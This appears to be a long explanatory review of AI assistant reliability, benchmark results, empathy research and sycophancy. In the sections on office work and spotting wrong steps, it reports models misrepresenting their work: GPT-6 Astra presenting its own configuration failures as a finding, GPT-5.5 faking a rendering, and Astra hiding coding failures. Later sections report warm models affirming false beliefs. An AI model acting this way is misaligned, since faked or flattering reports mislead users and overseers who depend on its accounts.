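Suppose a task has *n* steps and the assistant gets each one right with probability *p*. If the mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, then:

chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ

| Steps | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

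Few people would notice the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy on a single question. Over ten steps, though, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10%, and over 100 steps it raises the success rate from under 1% to about 37%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who only sees whether the whole task worked.

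### Checking and retrying

The formula assumes that every mistake stays in the answer. Early chat assistants came close to this because they wrote the answer directly and built on whatever they had already written. Newer models write out intermediate reasoning first, which splits a hard step into easier ones. They can also use a calculator program for arithmetic or look up a timetable, test the result, and revise their work if it fails.

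The benefit depends on how many mistakes the test catches. Suppose it catches a share *c* of them and never rejects a correct step, and the model then gets one more try, which is as likely to succeed as the first:

new chance per step = p + (1 − p) × c × p

If *p* is 95% and a test catches 80% of mistakes, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all ten steps succeed 89% of the time, compared with 60% without the test. If the test catches only 20% of mistakes, all ten steps succeed just 66% of the time. A model can test a computer program by running it, but it has no similar way to check whether a tired six-year-old will enjoy a third museum.

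*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the AI-testing non-profit METR, attributes AI models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use.

A model's mistakes on repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, a model would succeed in all six runs on only about 2% of tasks and fail in all six on another 2%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps in some cases, but not when the model lacks a necessary ability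 or misunderstands the task in the same way each time.

The simple formula also predicts that longer tasks are always harder, since they offer more chances for error. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

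### Complaints that are out of date

In 2023 and 2024, people often complained that assistants got sums wrong, booked two appointments in the same slot, or forgot halfway through a menu that one guest was vegetarian. These complaints no longer describe the best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The model can also fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

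METR measures progress with the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

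The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

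A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and it can't necessarily be trusted with shorter ones. People booking flights want much better odds than 50%. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Given the findings above, that figure is only a rough illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

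The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and most involve software. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

### Ordinary office work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to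 better work by people, which seriously limits their ability to check their own work.

An earlier round in October, which covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), shows how an error in one step can make the later ones unreliable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every later step would have been reasonable if the data had been sound.

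Epoch's test is somewhat biased against the models, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. "None" therefore refers to the tasks that remain, not to everything the staff do. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre in the November round.

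Other tests of long tasks use different standards. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which a model must complete projects using thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare a model's work with a paid freelancer's. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers requests inside small simulated companies and scores only the records the model leaves behind, not its own account of what it did.

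| Test | Best model in the results | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Fable 5 | Met every criterion on 3% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | Matched or beat the freelancer on 15.8% of projects |
| AutomationBench, human resources tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | Scored 43.3% |

Low scores on all-or-nothing tests are partly due to errors adding up across criteria. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. The other 88% of its work may need just a few corrections, which makes it still useful to someone who can find the faults. Scores are also rising fast. The best model on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5% when the test came out, eight months before Fable 5's result.

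Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measure of its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very approximate because they depend on how Naam matched different models and measures. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier to check.

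The same article describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls borderline acceptable. Models a year earlier had been clearly below that level.

Heavy users of the newest models describe the remaining faults in similar terms. Discussing Claude in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, thinks the gaps are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. These are impressions, but Mowshowitz's matches the most common complaint in the user studies from 2024 and 2026.

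### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Some leading models still make up facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them with factual questions on a broad range of topics. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

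The 59% rate applies only to questions Astra doesn't know the answers to, so it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. With a rate of 59%, it will give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance on the other 16. With a rate of 10%, it will give four wrong answers.

A model can know a lot and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. For a single question, a user might prefer the model that knows more. But in a plan with many steps, a guessed opening time can determine the order of a whole day, so a model that marks the time as missing may be more useful. The test consists of isolated questions, so it doesn't measure how often guesses spoil a longer task. Looking up the opening time would also reduce a model's need to guess.

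### The best model and the default model

Most of these results concern the strongest models, which many people don't use. OpenAI's launch announcement promised GPT-6 Astra to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, but not to free users. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison by the small French website Le Recul, concluded that a $20 monthly subscription didn't allow normal use of either model. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra for people's hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work.

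How much performance people lose with a cheaper model depends on the model. On Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 60. It matched the original GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, which are much cheaper to run, scored 36. The price differences explain why companies don't give everyone the best model. In the AA-Briefcase test, a task cost about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and more than $31 with Claude Fable 5.

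The choice between good models may hardly matter for short requests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most household purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This fits the way errors compound, since a small difference in the error rate per step matters mainly in tasks with many steps.

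Slower reasoning models are becoming more common at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) analyses how businesses use its most capable reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to these models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while all requests per user grew 1.4-fold. This implies that the models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

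Growth was somewhat faster in departments where a new model had improved more on a test of professional tasks. But the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be due to chance. The data come from the Business and Enterprise plans, so they don't show how often people at home use slower reasoning when they ask for a budget or an itinerary.

### Why a wrong step is hard to spot

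On planning and travel, there is much less evidence from real users than from benchmarks. Wang and Liu's planning study and the student pilot by Ojewale and colleagues recorded failures in ordinary use, such as the itinerary that ignored a late-night landing, but both studies are too small to show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

Even an attentive user can miss a wrong step. Suppose a family of four has £1,200 for three nights away. The assistant budgets £152 for trains, £480 for a hotel and £360 for food, which leaves £208 for activities. But the £152 covers only four single tickets at £38 each and omits the journey home. Including it raises the train cost to £304 and leaves £56 for activities.

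The wrong fare looks plausible, and the steps that follow from it, including the addition, are correct. A person who was unsure about the fare might have hesitated or added a question mark, but an assistant often states a wrong figure as confidently as a right one. Spotting the mistake takes outside knowledge of the fares, which is often what the user wanted from the assistant.

People can miss a fault even when they have what they need to detect it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted recommendations that broke a requirement shown on the screen.

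Some faults are harder to notice in better models. The Decoder reports that in the AA-Briefcase test, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only became clear from combining several sources. In the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and the only way to detect this was to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

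A second AI model can help check the work, but it misses similar kinds of errors. In that test, another AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The best model still fell short of the freelancer on 84% of projects.

A model's own report on its work is not a dependable check either. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen notes that the headline gives no baseline for the comparison, so the size of the problem is unclear.

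People also have less reason to look for mistakes when there are fewer of them. If one plan in 50 contains a serious error and checking a plan takes ten minutes, a person spends more than eight hours checking for each error found. That isn't worth it for a week of dinners, but it may be for a non-refundable trip. The time is best spent on the figures that later steps depend on, such as dates, fares and the number of people. In the holiday budget, looking up the return fare would have exposed the mistake in a minute, but adding up the column again would not have exposed it.

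## What people find missing in an assistant's empathy

Users can't check an assistant's sympathy the way they can check a fact, and they react to it in opposite ways. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, published in October 2026, concerns a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful events. One participant complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another knew the message was automated but still found it "kind".

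In experiments, raters often judge AI-written replies more empathic than human ones, yet people value a reply less when they believe an AI wrote it. Both findings can be true because "empathy" covers several different things.

### Four things called empathy

Suppose a woman tells a colleague that her dog has died. He might do any of the following:

- recognise her feeling, for example by noticing that she also feels guilty about calling the vet too late
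- express concern, by saying "I'm so sorry, you looked after him so well"
- feel concern, which means that her sadness really affects him
- choose to spend effort on her, by giving up his lunch break to listen

A written reply can show the first two directly, but readers have to infer the other two from what they know about the writer. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to truly feel, care or invest in a relationship, so an assistant's reply can be excellent in the first two and still lack what the reader wanted.

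Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective or emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person's welfare and wanting to help. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports a call for researchers to name the part they mean, because the general word is often misleading. Many experiments still use one overall rating. It measures perceived empathy, which is how much a reply makes someone feel understood and cared for, whatever produced the reply.

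### Replies judged by their wording

The best-known early result comes from Ayers and colleagues (2023), who compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. But ChatGPT's answers were much longer, and the doctors weren't taking part in a test of compassion when they answered strangers on the forum.

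In most of the eight studies in the review that measured empathy, AI replies did at least as well as doctors' replies, and one study found no significant difference. In a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT-4 averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors averaged 2.70.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) made the comparison fairer by asking the human writers to be compassionate. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online workers. In the other two, they came from five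 volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto.

GPT-4's replies scored higher for compassion than the human replies in all four experiments. In the first, where nobody knew the source, they averaged 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.50. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. The crisis volunteers did no better than the hand-picked online workers, perhaps because the volunteers normally help people by telephone rather than in writing.

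In the last experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 had its largest lead on caring (3.24 against 2.69), which covered things a reader can see on the page, such as offering support or voicing concern. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4 was better at expressing concern in a short written message. Because the raters were reading about someone else's life, their ratings don't show how the people in the stories would have felt.

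### What the AI label changes

In two of these experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the replies with or without accurate labels. The table shows how much higher GPT-4's replies scored on the five-point compassion scale.

| Human writers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selected online workers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

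The labels removed more than half the lead, but GPT-4 stayed ahead. The result is a simple subtraction:

AI's lead with labels = lead from the wording − loss from the labels

For the crisis volunteers, 0.83 for wording minus a loss of 0.45 leaves 0.38. The two findings that seemed to conflict measure different parts of this calculation. Raters who compare an AI reply with a human one mostly judge the wording, while researchers who put different labels on the same reply measure the loss.

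In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation of their own and then read a reply from Bing Chat or from another person. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people also felt more heard when a reply was labelled as human. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

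*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI, with nine studies and 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. People who believed this rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. Some suspected that the supposed human had used AI, and they rated the reply lower.

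In the first study, the label changed the empathy rating by 0.34 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who was told a human wrote the reply would rate it higher than one who was told an AI did about 60% of the time. A Stanford student repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 people. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports average ratings of about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Both groups found the replies very empathic, so people still valued the comfort when it was labelled as AI, though less.

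Rubin and colleagues also varied which part of empathy the AI emphasised. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that labelling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference when the reply showed understanding. Replies that shared the person's feelings or offered care scored higher when people thought a human had written them. The fourfold distinction predicts this pattern, because a reader can see from the words whether a reply has understood the problem, but the value of "I feel so sad for you" depends on the reader believing that someone feels sad.

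Part of the loss, though, is ordinary distrust of AI. In an experiment on medical advice, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that an AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and ratings of reliability by 0.28. A label saying that a doctor had used AI lowered them about as much. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a comparison of therapy transcripts in which readers preferred the AI versions until they learned who had written them, and then rated the human transcripts higher for both empathy and factual correctness. The belief that machines have no feelings can't easily explain the change in ratings of factual correctness.

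The label doesn't always matter much, either. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested advice to a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for quality, understanding and concern, and the labels had no significant effect. Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't remember what the instructions had told them about the author. The researchers excluded them, but the rest may also have paid little attention to the label.

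They therefore repeated the experiment with 500 people and showed the label on every page. This time, advice labelled as AI scored lower for overall quality and for shared feeling (3.08 compared with 3.41 out of 5). It also scored lower for understanding and concern, but those differences missed the study's strict threshold for significance. Shared feeling was also the only part of empathy where GPT-4's advice had no advantage over human advice in either experiment. Participants judged advice for an imaginary friend, and people may care more about who is giving the advice when the problem is their own.

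### Preferring a person to a better-written reply

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are writing to a friend or a chatbot, and they can choose between them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave 691 people this choice in four studies. In three of them, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Each time, they picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the label was always true. In the fourth study, participants described six experiences of their own, and the researchers obtained real replies to up to two of them from GPT-4o or an online worker.

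People chose the human in 57% to 62% of cases, even though they rated the AI replies as more empathic and felt more heard when reading them. On a seven-point scale, the AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher when students had written the human replies, about 0.2 higher when the human replies came from the selected writers and crisis volunteers of the earlier study, and 0.26 higher for people's own experiences.

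People rated only the replies they had asked for, which weakens these ratings because someone who picks the AI deck for a particular problem may already expect it to help. The preference for people was not universal, as about a quarter of participants in two of the studies mostly chose AI. The human was a stranger, so the results don't show how an assistant compares with a close friend.

In one of the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people could get an AI reply at once or wait for a human one, and many waited. Some were willing to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even without a reply, so better wording can't explain their choice.

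In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) explains what is missing in terms of effort. A friend has limited time and attention, so giving you some of it is a sign that you matter to them in particular. An AI gives up neither when it replies, and it would have sent the same reply to anybody who typed the same message. On this view, people miss the sign that they matter to someone, and better wording can't supply it.

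The evidence on effort supports only half of this argument. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, and in two studies this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have judged the AI as if it were a person, who would have had to work hard to write such a careful reply. Human effort therefore matters a lot, but the average stranger's reply shows little of it.

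*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, objects that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child recognises it as genuine, and attitudes towards AI may change. The example is only partly convincing, because the parent really does care. It shows that real concern can be valuable even when the recipient doesn't recognise it, but not that a reply with no concern behind it is just as valuable.

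### Training models to sound warmer

Companies can train a model to express more concern for its users, even though they can't easily make it have that concern. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 but used five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and a Qwen model.

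The researchers took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, gave the original and warm versions the same factual questions, and counted the wrong answers.

| Test | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
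| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 points on average. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages.) Their statistical model can also be written in terms of odds:

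new odds of a wrong answer = old odds × e^0.4266 ≈ old odds × 1.53

A model's error rate would then rise from 10% to about 15%, or from 20% to about 28%.

The gap changed when the question included a personal remark. If the user sounded sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

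Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap rose to 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, and the effect was strongest when the user was sad. A sad user may find it especially hard to check the answer.

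Several controls suggest that the warmth caused the errors. The warm models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but this explained very little of the gap in error rates. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

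### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

A reply can be warm without being false. "I'm sorry you've had such an awful week. The capital is Paris, though" expresses concern and corrects the mistake. In the experiment on quarrels described earlier, Cheng and colleagues likewise included replies that were friendly in tone but critical of what the person had done.

However, the training made this separation harder. According to an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote the training replies under instructions to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings, and give reassurance and encouragement. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn to affirm people's factual beliefs as well as their feelings. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops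 commonly contains hidden meat, one warm model welcomed the question and then agreed that many products can contain it.

Errors also rose in some cases when the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training the models for it, by up to 14 points when the user held a false belief. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those from training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may have learned from human text to associate kindness with softening the truth. Raters may also reward warmth over accuracy during preference training.

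They don't claim that every way of adding warmth would do this. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues described earlier, asking Gemini for both accuracy and warmth made it less sycophantic without making it colder, though asking only for accuracy reduced sycophancy further. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy seems to be a strong default that developers can reduce, but nobody has yet shown that they can remove it.

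### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. A few months later, in August, it launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was curt and cold, and some said they had lost a companion.

Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The following week, it made GPT-5 friendlier with small touches such as "Good question", and said that it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default, and added more tone presets. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is several hundred thousand people.

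These users valued the way the AI talked to them even though they knew it was an AI. Their reaction usefully qualifies the label experiments, which mostly measure responses to a single reply from an unfamiliar source. It doesn't show exactly what they missed, because the two models differed in warmth, agreement and much else, and familiarity also matters. It also doesn't show how most users felt, since people who preferred GPT-5's manner had little reason to campaign.

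In late 2026, ChatGPT's default tone is still a compromise. Users who find it too cold or too gushing can choose a different one, but this changes how the assistant expresses concern, not whether its judgement is sound. The comparison by Klem and Peters suggests that ChatGPT is still more indulgent in the consumer app than through the developer interface.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. One analysed what people did on the platform, and the other was a randomised trial.

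*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of empathy, affection or support, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those that did. A joint summary by OpenAI and MIT, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group often had emotional conversations.

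Members of that group were more likely to agree with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". This is a correlation, so confiding in ChatGPT may make people see it as a friend, or people who already see it that way may confide in it more. Because such use is concentrated in a small group, serious effects on a few people might not show up in an average across all users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal matters (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal matters (such as remote work) or anything they liked. They measured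 loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than impersonal ones, but with less dependence and less problematic use when use was moderate. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users. People can come to depend on a chatbot for everyday help as well as for confiding. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (2024), 11 of 23 students mentioned feeling dependent on ChatGPT, and many of them used it for essays and homework.

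The trial's most alarming result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes. Voice modes were also associated with better well-being in brief use but worse well-being in prolonged daily use. Randomisation doesn't support a causal reading of these results, because the researchers assigned the mode and the subject but let people decide how long to chat. Loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, rather than the other way round. The same problem applies to the finding that people who had a stronger tendency to become attached, or who saw the AI as a possible friend, were more likely to suffer negative effects.

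Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without it. The researchers relied on participants' own reports and studied only adults in the United States. The trial lasted four weeks, and OpenAI acknowledges that changes in well-being may take longer to appear.

The three-week experiment described earlier varied the content of the replies instead. It found that uncritical agreement had small effects on how ready people were to take personal problems to an assistant and how satisfied they were with real-life social contact.

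## How users change their habits in response

Someone who notices that an assistant flatters them can skip the praise, change the prompt or settings, try another product, or stop asking for its opinion. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is the most detailed account of these choices. It draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from 54,014 users of r/ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. r/ChatGPT is a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and is independent of OpenAI.

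### Noticing flattery

The wording is the easiest sign to spot. Users complained about replies that called a routine question beautiful or perfect, and about closing offers of further help.

Some users tested ChatGPT. One who relied on it for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others pretended to be someone else, or put the same question to Claude, Gemini or a search engine. Some noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they framed a question differently.

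Planting a bad idea is probably the best of these tests, because the user already knows what a good reply should contain. But it works only on subjects the user understands, where they need the least help. Comparing chatbots provides weaker evidence, since two assistants can make the same mistake and the harsher one isn't necessarily right. Reversing the framing is useful if the user asks each version several times, because answers also vary by chance.

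Comparisons from memory are less reliable. One user recalled the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. But OpenAI released the update it later withdrew for being too flattering in late April, so the user may have misremembered or may have meant an earlier version.

### What users do about it

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked it what they had overlooked, or had it write its own instructions against flattery. One limited follow-up questions to an "initiative" mode and otherwise wanted only the answer. Another advised telling ChatGPT what to do rather than what not to do.

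Some users tried to hide the answer they were hoping for. One suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than mentioning feeling unwell after eating one and asking whether bananas are an allergen. This removes the hint, but also the symptom, which a useful answer depends on. Asking "I felt unwell after eating a banana. What could explain it?" would include the symptom without suggesting an allergy.

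Other users changed their own behaviour. Some learned to skip the compliments, some moved to another chatbot, and a few stopped discussing personal matters with AI. People also combined approaches. One user described settings that made ChatGPT push back and also reported switching to Grok.

Many people on the forum liked the affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.96% of the discussion and serious concerns in 9.46%. Those who valued it included people with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said it had helped them through a crisis. The researchers therefore argue that assistants should vary how agreeable they are depending on the situation. These accounts show that people felt helped, but not how they would have fared with a kind but more critical reply.

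The near-tie doesn't show that users in general are evenly divided. The percentages come from word lists, which can't reliably recognise sarcasm, so "I love being called a genius for boiling pasta" could count as praise. The 73 search terms included general words such as "conversation" and "letter", so some of the material may have had little to do with flattery. People who post on a forum may have stronger feelings than those who don't, and the period studied includes the protests over GPT-4o's removal in August 2025.

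### Asking instead of telling

Asking neutral questions has the best experimental support of the users' remedies. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. The statements differed in how certain they sounded, whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and whether they began with "I believe" or "the user believes". Two AI judges scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

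*Ask Don't Tell*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, reports almost no sycophancy in answers to questions. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for replies to statements. Models were also more sycophantic when users sounded more certain and when they stated an opinion in the first person.

The test itself creates part of this gap, because a bare question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Asking a question does little to prevent sycophancy when the story before it favours one side. In the study of students' chat histories described earlier, models often sided with the user even though each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

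Dubois and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite a statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. Users can rephrase their statements as questions themselves. But the study used single, invented messages on matters with no correct answer, so the benefit may differ in a long conversation.

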